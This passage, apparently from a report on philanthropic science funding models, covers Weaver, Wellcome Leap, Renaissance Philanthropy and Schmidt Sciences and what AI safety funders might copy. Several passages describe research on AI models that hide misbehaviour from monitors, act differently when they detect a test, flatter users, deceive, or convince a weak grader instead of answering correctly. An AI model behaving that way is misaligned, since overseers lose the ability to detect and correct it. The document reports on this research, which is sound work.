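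Pnina Abir-Am, another historian of science, challenged the standard account in 1982, and four historians published replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes the dispute. Abir-Am argues that the foundation paid well-chosen scientists to bring the techniques of physics into biology, which she calls colonisation. The foundation was among the steadiest funders of this work between 1930 and 1960. Abir-Am accepts that it sped up the use of molecular methods, but she argues that this doesn't show it played an important part in creating molecular biology as a discipline, which she dates to the 1960s.

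García Deister goes further and questions whether molecular biology grew by solving problems that the foundation had identified in advance. Kohler moved some way in this direction in a 1991 book, arguing that Weaver cared more about helping individuals who worked across disciplines than about solving any particular problem.

This disagreement is partly about what to count. The case that Weaver helped spread new instruments and habits through biology is strong, but it is much harder to show that biologists would have taken far longer without him. Others shared the idea, but few could have paid for it. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, describes Rockefeller as the dominant funder of basic biology until the Second World War. Such a dominant funder can speed up a field considerably, but its mistakes matter more too. CSPO notes that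 historians also dispute whether Rockefeller concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research.

After the war, federal funding exceeded the foundation's, and in 1951 Weaver presented a plan to leave the field. He turned to agriculture, where the foundation's money could still make a difference.

### How a Wellcome Leap programme works

Leap's programmes are much shorter than Weaver's and typically last three years, according to the encyclopedia article *Wellcome Leap*. Each has a programme director and a specific goal, with a number and a date if possible. Uzima, which Leap announced with the Gates Foundation in October 2026, aims to show that selected countries can halve their stillbirth rates within a decade, according to Leap's *UZIMA* (2026).

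For a typical programme, Leap publishes a call for proposals open to universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world. It then assembles a portfolio of teams with different skills. Ken Gabriel, a senior Leap executive who had worked at DARPA, told Research Professional News in *The Wellcome Trust's spinoff fund takes off* that Leap would not divide $50 million into fifty pieces. The researchers stay at their own institutions and sometimes meet to discuss progress towards the common goal. The programme director "adjusts, iterates, and directs" the teams, according to Wellcome Leap's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

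The master agreement that institutions sign in advance saves much time. A research funding agreement can otherwise take as long as a year to finalise, according to Cambridge Network's *Sanger Institute joins Wellcome Leap Global Network*, and a joint project often cannot start until every institution has signed. Under the master agreement, Leap and the institution only have to agree on the cost and the description of the work, which often takes days. Twenty-one institutions joined the network at its launch in January 2021, and Wellcome Leap now counts more than 100.

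The agreement lets Leap cancel a project "for convenience", meaning without showing that anyone is at fault, although Leap says it would not normally do so. The researchers' institution has no matching right, because other teams in the programme may depend on its work. Either side can withdraw on thirty days' notice if the work proves infeasible.

Leap gives up its share of any joint invention to the institution but keeps a licence to use it for research. It can review a paper for thirty days before publication, and may ask for up to thirty more if the paper contains something to patent. If an institution makes no serious effort to commercialise a result, Leap can demand a plan and, after six months without progress, take over commercialisation. Universities may accept these terms more readily because Leap pays a project's full indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at government-certified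 rates.

### Quantum for Bio, from goal to prize

Quantum for Bio, or Q4Bio, is a useful example because Leap set a demanding target and then reported what happened. Leap launched the programme in 2023 to find out whether quantum computers could provably outperform conventional ones on important problems in biology and health. It had $50 million, with $40 million for research and up to $10 million for prizes. Quantum computers work with qubits, which follow the rules of quantum physics, and today's machines are still too limited for most applications.

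Shihan Sajeed, the programme director, had 30 months and teams that combined quantum software, hardware and biology. Six reached the final, led by the companies Infleqtion and Algorithmiq and the universities of Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Nottingham. Leap offered a grand prize of $5 million for beating the best conventional methods. It also offered $2 million to each team that met a lower standard, which had three parts:

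- the team had to run its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits;
- the program had to have a depth, roughly the number of steps performed one after another, in the range of 1,000 to 10,000;
- the team had to show a "clear trajectory" towards beating conventional computers later.

In April 2026 Wellcome Leap announced that Algorithmiq had won $2 million. Working with IBM and the Cleveland Clinic, its team had combined quantum and conventional computers to calculate properties of a light-activated cancer drug. Leap announced no grand prize. So after 30 months, the programme had not shown that quantum computers were better for any of these problems, and Leap had awarded a fifth of the prize money. The press release was more upbeat, describing a "credible path to near-term quantum advantage". Sajeed said the field now understood much better where quantum computing could and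 could not create value.

That may well be worth $40 million, but it isn't the result Leap hoped for. An outsider can tell the difference because Leap tied the grand prize to a comparison with the best conventional methods. The lower prize is harder to check because somebody has to judge whether a trajectory is clear. Leap expects to launch a follow-on programme.

### What Leap has achieved so far

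Other Leap programmes have produced results closer to use. In Utero, a $50 million programme launched in 2022, aimed to measure and predict how a pregnancy develops. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found markers in the blood for several complications, and in January 2026 Leap agreed with Medicines360, a women's health organisation, to develop tests based on them. Uzima will build on the same work. A programme on the first 1,000 days of life created playrooms with instruments that measure how young children's thinking develops, and Wellcome expects caregivers to have the programme's new tools by 2030. Pamela Bjorkman, who leads a vaccine laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, estimates that Leap cut part of her research from two years to six months, though Leap funded her research and the estimate appears on Leap's website.

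Almost all the evidence has this weakness because it comes from Leap, its main funder or people they have paid. Inside Philanthropy's *Why One of the Largest Health Funders Launched a Spinoff Research Organization*, an outside view from 2022, concluded that it was too early to know whether Leap would do better than the existing research system. No independent evaluation seems to have settled the question since.

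Wellcome will count Leap as a success if, by 2030, it has produced a small number of breakthroughs that change practice in a field, transform how doctors deal with a health problem or open new areas of research. These breakthroughs should have taken five to ten years instead of twenty, and others should have picked them up for further funding or development. Uzima is an early sign of further funding, since the Gates Foundation and Leap are each putting in $50 million over the first three years. The comparison with twenty years is much harder to test, because nobody will see how long the same research would have taken under ordinary grants.

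Wellcome committed more money before these results were available, awarding Leap about £466 million in June 2024 for the six years to November 2030, according to 360Giving's *Wellcome Leap Inc. Additional Funding to Main Award*. The published case for the award was that Leap had met or exceeded all its organisational goals in three years instead of five. The case was also that Leap needed steady funding to develop enough senior staff to plan for succession, which would reduce one of its key risks. This suggests that Leap still depends heavily on a few people.

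Leap now depends somewhat less on a single donor. Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's organisation, agreed in September 2025 to a $100 million partnership on women's health, and the Gates Foundation followed a year later. Leap also gained a new chairman in 2026 and three directors from finance and the health industry. Wellcome's annual payments to Leap fell from £132 million in 2023/24 to £89 million in 2024/25, according to Devex's *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025*, though a single year's drop may only reflect when programmes needed the money.

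Leap had a large donor before it had a programme, but Speculative Technologies, the non-profit that Benjamin Reinhardt founded to try out his plan for a private DARPA, had to raise money for each programme separately. A manager in that position has to win over donors before hiring any researchers. Each donor in effect has a veto, and a technically strong programme that no donor likes never starts. Renaissance Philanthropy has since built a larger organisation that raises money for one fund at a time.

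### What AI safety funders can borrow

The master agreement is probably the easiest part of Leap to copy. Much AI safety research takes place in universities, whose lawyers would raise the same questions about ownership and publication with each new agreement. A version for AI safety would need less about patents and sales, and more about access to models and the right to publish results that embarrass the company that supplied the model.

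Weaver's habit of asking who else would pay also applies to AI safety. He left most of nutrition research to government and the drug industry, and a safety funder could likewise leave AI companies to pay for work that makes their own products more reliable. The AI safety field is still small enough for a programme manager to visit many of its research groups, as Weaver's officers did. But a manager who relies on personal impressions needs a check on them, such as written reasons for each rejection.

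Goals are harder to transfer to AI safety. Health workers can count stillbirths, so in ten years Uzima's funders should be able to say whether the rate has halved, even if they disagree about why. The worst harms that AI safety researchers worry about have not happened, and nobody can count the disasters a method has prevented, so researchers have to use indirect measures. For example, they might train a model to misbehave in secret and measure how often a new monitor catches it. A good score shows that the monitor works on that model, but a more capable model might hide its behaviour in ways the researchers did not think of.

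Q4Bio is a closer precedent than Uzima here, because its main target was set relative to the best existing method. An AI safety programme could offer a prize for a monitor that catches substantially more hidden misbehaviour than any current one. An independent team would design the test and keep it secret until the end. The programme manager would have to update the comparison during the programme, because companies release new models every few months. By the third year, a monitor that beats the first year's best method may be protecting against models that hardly anyone still uses.

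## How Renaissance Philanthropy builds a fund around a director

Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit, helps would-be fund directors win over donors. Tom Kalil, its chief executive, and Kumar Garg, its president, launched it in 2024. Both came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), they thank Eric and Wendy Schmidt for "generous and early support".

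Kalil takes Warren Weaver as a model. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he and Anna McKelvey argue that rich people give away little of their wealth partly because they can't find someone like Weaver, or don't want to employ and supervise a team. They point out that 15 of 18 Nobel prizewinners in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average 19 years before the prize. That suggests Weaver was good at spotting talent, but it is weaker evidence of his effect on the field, because such a dominant funder would have supported many future winners anyway. Kalil and McKelvey propose that several donors share one expert.

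### The thesis, the director and the anchor donor

An expert director leads a thesis-driven fund for a limited time, based on a thesis about what would move a field forward. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Thesis-Driven Philanthropic Funds*, the director has to explain in the thesis how the grants would lead to the goal, why the time is right and why nobody else is already doing the work. The thesis also needs a deadline, a budget, sample grants and measures of progress. Some of the measures can rest on expert judgement. Much of this resembles DARPA's Heilmeier Catechism, but the director must also estimate what would happen if the fund did not exist. Renaissance Philanthropy warns against following the plan too rigidly.

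The Talent Mobility Fund is a simple example. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer who left the Biden White House in 2022, had noticed that the US made little use of some existing visas for scientists. The O-1 visa has no annual cap and an acceptance rate above 90 per cent, but fewer than 5,000 scientists a year were getting one. Her thesis was that employers, law firms, government agencies and non-profits could bring in many more people without any change in the law. Open Philanthropy and Eric Schmidt gave early support, and other donors followed.

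Renaissance Philanthropy takes six to twelve months to develop a fund. Its staff look for possible leaders, theses and donors, and can start with any of the three. The most promising candidates become fellows, who typically receive six months of part-time or full-time funding and small sums for workshops and research. A fellow becomes a director after securing an anchor donor, who commits at least 20 to 30 per cent of the fund's target. The organisation then helps raise the rest and provides the grant-making systems, personnel management and accounts.

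The economist Jennifer Doleac announced in September that she was building a fund to reduce crime and violence (Doleac 2026, *What's next*). She is a fellow and an experienced funder. She oversaw more than $100 million a year at her previous employer, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, according to her *Bio*.

Once a fund opens, the director makes all the grant decisions. Donors can offer advice and contacts but, unlike donors to many other funds with several backers, they don't vote on grants. Kalil and McKelvey think this arrangement matters most when the projects have to reinforce one another, which is also the argument for letting a DARPA manager assemble a portfolio. The director may put together new teams and help them recruit staff or raise more money. The organisation's description of the job has much about this kind of help but little about changing milestones or stopping weak projects,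 which are a large part of how an ARPA manager directs a programme.

The organisation also advises against a fund when one existing team could solve the problem, and says donors should pay that team instead. A fund needs a narrow goal and, unless one donor is paying for everything, enough interested donors and a director who can raise money.

The practice of building a fund around a director predates Renaissance Philanthropy. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded a biotechnology company, started Longevity Impetus Grants in 2021 to fund unconventional research on the biology of ageing. He raised $26 million from technology entrepreneurs, had reviewers judge applications blind and decided within three weeks. The fund has made 98 grants, nearly a quarter of them to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. So one expert with a few willing donors can move fast and reach people whom older funders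 often miss. Kalil and McKelvey report only that grantees have started to publish, which does not show whether the research is better.

### What the $533 million includes

Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced in May that it had mobilised more than $533 million in two years. It had raised $268 million for its own programmes and funds and "unlocked" $265 million for other organisations. It had reported a total of $214 million after the first year, so the second year brought in about $319 million if both totals count the same things. The announcement does not include a figure for how much of the money raised had reached researchers.

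The organisation also does not define "unlocked". Kalil and Garg write that they have matched funders to organisations, so the word probably covers money that donors gave directly to someone else after advice or an introduction. Such a figure is hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to two projects connected with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Renaissance Philanthropy houses one, the Mathlib Initiative, and a separate organisation, the Lean FRO, runs the other. Renaissance Philanthropy could reasonably count the Lean FRO's share as unlocked. But Gerko's firm was already funding AI in mathematics, and he might have given the money without any introduction.

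An outsider can trace some of the $268 million to its donors. The Gates Foundation's *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund* (2025) records $3 million for AI coaching of teachers in Africa, and another Gates Foundation grant, of $550,000, helps pay for the management of a programme on mathematics teaching. XTX Markets has publicly committed $31.5 million, and Renaissance Philanthropy reports $20 million from Biohub and Wellcome for open-source scientific software. These make up about a fifth of the total. Other donors may well have published their gifts too.

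Tax returns would be more conclusive, because American charities have to report their income and grants each year. Holdings' *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund*, an entry in a directory of non-profits, shows that the charity gained its tax exemption in December 2024 but lists no return. It gives revenue of $4.8 million without a year, so the figure can't be used as a check.

### The AI for Math Fund from thesis to awards

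Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Somebody must first translate the proof into a formal language, which is slow. An AI system could do the translation or search for a proof, and Lean would catch its mistakes. To build such systems, researchers need large collections of formal mathematics and software that mathematicians will use. The AI for Math Fund is based on the view that no single university or company has enough reason to produce these shared tools and datasets.

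XTX Markets provided $9.2 million in December 2024. Kalil described the ultimate goal as a digital assistant for mathematicians like the ones programmers already had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024). The fund invited proposals for software, datasets, training materials and riskier research ideas, with grants of up to $1 million for up to two years. Applicants had about five weeks to send a short form, and the fund invited those who passed to submit a full proposal. Constantin's *AI for Math Fund announcement* (2024) named seven advisers, including the mathematician Terence Tao.

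By autumn 2025 the fund had awarded $18 million to 29 teams, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025). That was nearly double the original budget and averaged about $620,000 per team. One team is writing open-source software to translate whole research papers into a form that Lean can check, according to EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025). Another plans to connect a large number theory database to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, as MIT News reports. The projects could help each other, since better translation would add to the formal mathematics available and a larger library would make new papers easier to translate.

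XTX added $13.5 million in March 2026, with $10.5 million for a second round and $3 million for small grants and other support for the field (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Decisions on the second round were due in August. The fund also pays students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks with one of the first 29 teams. Grantees must make all their code, data and results freely available.

Its results so far are mostly awards. First-round projects can run well into 2027, and no evaluation of them seems to have appeared. The premise that others would not do the work may also be weaker than it was in 2024. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians respond to the rapid rise of AI in their field. The effort has a somewhat different purpose, but it shows that XTX is no longer the only large donor interested in the subject.

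The fund also follows the model less closely than might be expected of one of the organisation's main examples. One company supplied all the money announced so far, so nobody had to bring a group of donors together. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* names no director, and the fund finds its main projects through open calls. It works much like a conventional call for proposals, but privately funded. Nice's fund grew out of one person's experience and is a better example of building around a director.

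### Training future programme managers

Renaissance Philanthropy also runs the Big if True Science (BiTS) accelerator, which teaches scientists to design and lead research programmes. Most scientists learn to write proposals for their own laboratory, but the accelerator asks them to plan how they would solve a problem if they could bring together the best 10 to 15 groups, laboratories or companies. It then helps them find a position at an ARPA-like agency or funding for the programme, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Programs*. The organisation also maintains a network of more than 200 current and former managers from DARPA and similar agencies.

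By April 2026 the accelerator had announced cohorts for the UK, the EU, the Americas and Japan, with about 45 fellows in total. Their subjects include plasma chemistry and rat poison. None of the fellows is working on preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems, though one, Chris Ganje, is planning ways to screen biological designs produced with AI. Some fellows have since taken jobs at Google DeepMind and SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. Open Philanthropy gave the accelerator $250,000 from its programme on economic growth and scientific progress, not from its AI safety budget.

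The accelerator could still help with the shortage of qualified managers in AI safety, because designing a programme is partly a general skill. Either its graduates would have to learn the field, or safety researchers would have to take the accelerator's course.

### No fund for AI safety yet

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds* listed twelve funds in spring 2026, none of them for AI safety. They covered climate and energy, education, mathematics, scientific software, astronomy, social services, immigration and British research. The organisation has since worked on ideas for housing and crime, but it does not seem to have opened an AI safety fund by December 2026. It has applied the model mainly to related subjects, especially the use of AI in science and teaching.

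Of Renaissance Philanthropy's funds, the AI for Math Fund comes closest to funding AI safety science. Some safety researchers hope to prove mathematically that software, and perhaps one day an AI system, will stay within set limits, which would require better tools for writing and checking proofs. In Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, Kalil mentions stronger hardware and software security as a possible benefit. He also hopes to improve the reasoning of AI models, which could just as easily lead to dangerous abilities sooner. The fund chooses projects for their value to mathematics, so any gain in safety would be a by-product.

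By the organisation's own criteria, "AI safety" would be too broad a goal for one fund. A narrower goal might suit a fund well, such as developing a set of open tests for whether a model is hiding what it can do. Several groups would have to contribute models, data and experiments, and one director could make sure that these fitted together. The organisation gives AI as an example of a field in which a donor could rely on an expert's judgement instead of spending years hiring staff.

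### How far the venture capital comparison holds

Renaissance Philanthropy's *The Fund Model* likens donors to the limited partners in a venture capital fund and fund leaders to the general partners. Limited partners are investors who promise money to a general partner, and the general partner chooses the companies. The investors can't veto individual investments, but they eventually see how much money comes back, and a general partner with poor returns will struggle to raise another fund.

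This copies the delegation but not the financial return. No donor expects the money back, and the director has no share of any profit to lose. Renaissance Philanthropy answers that the thesis sets goals and measures in advance, and that donors should judge the director on the whole portfolio. How well this works depends on the goal. Nice's donors can count O-1 visas, even if they disagree about why the number rose. XTX will find it much harder to tell whether 29 grants sped up mathematicians' discoveries.

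Donors also rely on advice from an organisation with an interest in the outcome. Renaissance Philanthropy's staff recommend whether philanthropists should support a fund, but they also recruit directors, develop theses and prepare the case for investment. *Director, Research and Origination, Fund Ecosystem*, the organisation's 2026 job advertisement, illustrates this conflict. The new employee would probably examine 25 to 30 funds and initiatives briefly each year and fully evaluate fewer than half of them. The employee is expected to reject ideas when the evidence is against them. But the advertisement also defines success as having helped to support or start more than 20 initiatives and funds within two years, which gives the employee a reason to favour approval. A donor considering a large gift would benefit from paying for a second opinion.

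Directors can keep their other work, which the organisation says helps attract experts who would never take a full-time foundation job. But a part-time director may be choosing between colleagues and competitors when deciding whom to fund. This could happen often in AI safety, where many of the experts work for AI companies or for groups that need grants. The organisation asks for directors of "deep integrity", but its description of the model includes no rule for handling such conflicts.

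Donors may also disagree about the thesis. Kalil and McKelvey say donors should examine the thesis and the director carefully before committing, then defer to the director. Most of the argument then happens at the start, when the anchor donor has great power because the fund can't open without one. Later, the director may need more money from the same donors, so he or she has good reason to listen to them even though they have no vote. Kalil and McKelvey accept that shared decisions are sometimes better.

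The advice on anchor donors is also hard to follow in full. The anchor gift can be as little as 20 per cent of the target, but the organisation says it should be enough for the director to achieve the desired impact if no one else gives. A director who raises only a fifth of the budget will nearly always have to aim lower.

Another problem is that useful work may need money after the fund closes. Someone has to maintain a proof tool as Lean changes, for example. The organisation tells directors to plan for this in the thesis, including how others will expand the work. In mathematics, its Mathlib Initiative partly addresses the problem by paying professional reviewers to support the library's volunteers. The organisation has also so far kept enlarging the AI for Math Fund instead of winding it down.

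The Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund for several AI companies and philanthropies, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, which the companies had founded, took over management of the fund. A thesis-driven fund may have nobody to take over once its donors have paid what they pledged and moved on. A director in AI safety would therefore have to find later funders for the best projects well before the fund's closing date, while there was still money to keep the teams together.

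## How Schmidt Sciences sets an AI safety agenda and awards grants

Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, so it doesn't need to gather several donors behind one expert, the way Renaissance Philanthropy does. Its staff publish a research agenda, invite proposals that fit it and choose among them with the help of outside reviewers. It is a small funder compared with Coefficient Giving, with an estimated two full-time staff for AI safety.

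### From better tests to a science of misalignment

The programme began with a fairly narrow subject, testing large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI Research Agenda* (2024), the staff wrote that no clear way had emerged to tell whether an LLM was safe. They wanted better methods for designing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and wanted these methods to stay useful as the technology changed. An ordinary benchmark soon becomes less useful because it may be too easy for new models, or its answers may be in their training data.

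The first awards followed in February 2025, when the programme was called AI Safety Science. Schmidt Sciences divided $10 million among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The grantees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, so researchers evidently didn't have to share one view of the danger to win a grant. Grantees could also use computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and credits for querying OpenAI's models.

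The next call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), opened that March. It concerned "reasoning" models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. DeepSeek had released R1, one of the best known, less than two months earlier. Applicants had seven weeks to describe, in up to 500 words, the most critical safety problem or opportunity these models had created and their own plan to address it. The staff then invited some applicants to submit full proposals for projects of 12 to 18 months and up to $500,000. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects on this subject.

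By 2026 Schmidt Sciences had renamed the programme the Science of Trustworthy AI. Testing was now one part of a much wider agenda, which also sought to explain why models misbehave and how people could control models more capable than themselves. The largest grants on offer had grown tenfold, to $5 million or more.

### How a published agenda steers research

A published agenda can influence research before anyone applies. Scientists seeking funding look for questions they could answer, and some write proposals they would not otherwise have written. Staff also use the agenda to choose between proposals, since fit with it is the first criterion Schmidt Sciences lists. A proposal has to advance the scientific objective behind the questions, but it doesn't have to match any of them word for word.

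The staff also steer researchers' methods by publishing common reasons for rejection. One is proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing. For example, an applicant proposing a test of honesty has to explain why a high score would mean that a model is honest and hasn't just learned to pass. Applicants also do badly if their methods are vague or they don't explain what the field would learn if the project failed.

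This gives the funder much less control than a contract would, because a scientist can keep an existing plan and describe it in the funder's terms. The 2026 agenda contains nearly forty groups of questions, so most AI safety researchers could probably find one that suits them. The staff try to limit this by favouring proposals that pursue a few core questions deeply. Still, an outsider can't tell how many of the 47 projects from the first two rounds would have happened anyway. Warren Weaver had the same difficulty with his grants at the Rockefeller Foundation.

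### The three aims of the 2026 agenda

The first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways people didn't intend. Schmidt Sciences uses "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers towards, without assuming that the system has anything like an internal plan. Misalignment can arise when developers train a model on an objective that doesn't capture what they want. For instance, a model rewarded for users' approval may learn to flatter them.

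It can also arise because several kinds of behaviour satisfy the training objective equally well. Suppose the right answer to every maths problem in training is also the one the user guessed. A model that solves the problems and a model that repeats the guesses will get the same score, and they will differ only when a user guesses wrong. A sample question under this aim is which signals visible during training best predict that a model will misbehave once people use it. A good answer would let a developer fix the problem before release.

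The second aim is to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new conditions. A useful safety test has to measure the property it is meant to (construct validity) and predict how the model will behave in real use (predictive validity). It also has to remain informative after developers start training models to do well on it. The staff ask, among other things, when models behave differently because they detect a test, and how researchers can still learn from the results. They also want interventions that change what a model learns and not merely what it says. For example, they ask when changing a model's internal features works better than training it on examples of good behaviour.

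The third aim concerns oversight of AI systems that can do things their supervisors can't check. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker supervisor, such as dividing a hard task into easier parts or having two models debate in front of a judge. Schmidt Sciences considers most of this work theoretical so far and wants more experiments. It asks when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system and where the method fails. Researchers can already study this by having a small model grade a larger one on problems with known answers, then checking whether the larger model has learned to answer correctly or to convince the grader.

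This aim also includes risks from interacting AI systems, such as collusion. A separate joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers these risks.

### What the 2026 call offered

Applicants could request funding in one of two tiers, up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for one to three years. The deadline was 17 May 2026. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger projects, but it held them to a higher standard and gave priority to those that would be the lead researcher's main work. Manifund expected Schmidt Sciences to give about $20 million for AI safety in 2026, which would pay for only four projects of $5 million, or somewhat more if the estimate counts just the first year's payments.

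The call was open to universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world. Companies could take part but not lead a project. Indirect costs could make up at most 10 per cent of an award. Wellcome Leap pays these costs in full, so a university may have to subsidise a Schmidt project when it wouldn't have to subsidise a Leap one.

Researchers could ask for money to buy computing power or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. The funder also offers help from software engineers and credits for commercial AI models, though the credits don't include access to a closed model's weights.

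Staff and outside reviewers judge proposals "holistically", considering fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and the cost. Schmidt Sciences has not published weights for these criteria or a rule for combining reviewers' scores, so staff can probably support a daring proposal that divides the reviewers. No public record shows how often they do so or who makes the final decision.

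### Paying for one year at a time

Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. It warns applicants in its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that money for later years is "not assured". Each year the team reports its progress towards the goals in its proposal, and the next payment depends on that progress.

This lets the staff end a project easily, without a cancellation clause like Wellcome Leap's, because they never promised the second year's money. The annual decision also serves partly as a milestone, though a looser one. A DARPA manager might agree with a team that its monitor must catch 90 per cent of a model's hidden misbehaviour by the twelfth month. Schmidt Sciences has published no such requirement, and its staff seem free to renew a project that missed its goals for a good reason. They have not reported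 how many projects they have declined to renew.

The university carries more of the risk under this arrangement. A researcher may need a postdoctoral scientist for three years but have funding for only one year. Some universities, including those subject to French law, must secure several years of funding before they can advertise such a post. Schmidt Sciences will pay in advance if an applicant proves that this requirement applies, but it can then no longer withhold that part of the award.

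A gift comes with a simple letter, while a grant comes with a signed agreement on matters such as intellectual property and liability. Schmidt Sciences says gifts usually mean less administration and reporting for universities. It leaves out many of the terms that Leap settles in advance. Checking that a foreign institution is equivalent to an American charity can still take up to 90 days, and Schmidt Sciences pays for the check.

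### Funded projects and the missing 2026 awards

Aylin Caliskan, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, received $300,000 to study when, why and how LLMs do something like motivated reasoning, according to the lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Motivated reasoning is the habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. This matters for safety because developers often read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of trouble. If the model settled on its answer first and then wrote a justification, they could miss the real cause of its behaviour.

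Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs*, a selection of its grantees' work, includes two papers from the programme in 2026. One of them, *Item Response Scaling Laws*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to AI. The method uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, so a short, well-chosen test can be as informative as a long one. The paper uses it to estimate, with less testing, how models improve with scale, which fits the original agenda's interest in better testing.

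The other paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, is about malicious programs that spread between computers. It addresses a more immediate danger than most of the 2026 agenda does. Both papers came out more than a year after the first awards, which is a normal delay for academic research but a long one for AI.

Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to the 2026 calls of its decisions that summer. In mid-November, its home page listed several other awards from the autumn, including $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, but none from the Trustworthy AI call or the interpretability pilot. The staff may have chosen the winners without announcing them. The Tech Policy Lab, for instance, did not announce Caliskan's 2025 award until April 2026.

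### The pilot on detecting deception

Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in its interpretability pilot. Applications closed on 26 May 2026, and projects can last one to three years. The staff want tools that detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in LLMs. They define deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. Their examples include expressing misleading confidence, leaving out relevant facts and agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

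One common tool is a probe, a simple program trained to tell a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones using numbers recorded inside the model as it responds. It is hard to decide which answers to label dishonest, because a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken. Researchers can partly address this by asking the same question in a neutral setting. If the model answers correctly there but wrongly when the user seems to want a different answer, ignorance probably doesn't explain the error. In a related technique called steering, researchers change the internal numbers to make the model more truthful.

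The staff want tools that do better than methods without access to the model's weights. If a second AI model that reads only the conversation catches 80 lies out of 100, a probe that catches 75 of those 80 would add little in practice, even if researchers learned something about the model from it. The staff also welcome evidence that ordinary training consistently works better than steering. They exclude interpretability research without a clear application to deception, so many researchers in the field would have to adapt their work or apply elsewhere.

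If the pilot shows "signs of meaningful progress", Schmidt Sciences may invest much more. It has not said how much better than existing methods a tool would have to be. Grantees must send interim and final reports and meet programme officers, but these meetings are "not evaluative" and are meant to help the funder understand the effect of its funding. At ARPA-E, by contrast, a programme director rates every project each quarter.

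Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a more demanding test, a competition between red teams and blue teams. The red teams would presumably supply models that deceive in particular ways. The blue teams would have to find the deception without knowing its form in advance, so they couldn't tune their tools to a familiar example. No results seem to have appeared yet.

### How far the programme follows the ARPA model

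Michael Belinsky led the programme at its launch. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*, he previously advised foundations at the Bridgespan Group and co-founded Instiglio, which designs ways of paying for results in poorer countries. DARPA usually looks for managers with technical expertise in their programme's subject, whereas Belinsky's published biography mainly covers designing and funding programmes. Schmidt Sciences has also appointed Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher.

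Experts from universities, industry and non-profits informed the agenda, according to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The funder doesn't name them there or explain who made the final decisions. It also hasn't published an account of any internal approval procedure like DARPA's.

There is little evidence that staff redirect research. Schmidt Sciences says that gifts let it adapt an award's terms "to enhance scientific management", but its examples concern hiring rules and local law. The staff could still make next year's gift conditional on a change of direction, but with only two full-time posts, they could hardly steer 47 projects as closely as ARPA-E's directors steer theirs.

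Schmidt Sciences planned a first meeting of its grantees in California for 2025 and described the event to later applicants as annual. Researchers meet one another, other funders and safety staff from AI companies there. DARPA's workshops serve a similar purpose, but for projects that depend on one another.

| Feature | ARPA model | Schmidt Sciences | Evidence for Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
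| Writing the agenda | Manager proposes, director approves | Staff, advised by outside experts | Advice documented; staff authorship inferred |
| Goal | Specific, with measures of success | Broad questions; narrower in the interpretability pilot | Documented |
| Choosing projects | Manager can depart from reviewers' advice, with senior consent | Staff and reviewers judge "holistically" | Documented; power to overrule reviewers inferred |
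| Milestones | Manager negotiates and changes them | Renewal depends on progress towards the team's own goals | Documented; strict milestones not |
| Redirecting a project | Manager does so while it runs | Possible when renewing the award | Inferred |
| Ending a project | Senior staff agree | Staff can decline to pay for another year | Documented; actual use unknown |
| Bringing teams together | Workshops and interdependent projects | Annual meeting, shared computing | Documented |

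"ARPA-like" fairly describes the yearly payments and, to some extent, the interpretability pilot. It is too strong for the programme as a whole, because there is little evidence that staff steer the research once it has begun. The programme is closer to a conventional call for proposals with annual renewals.

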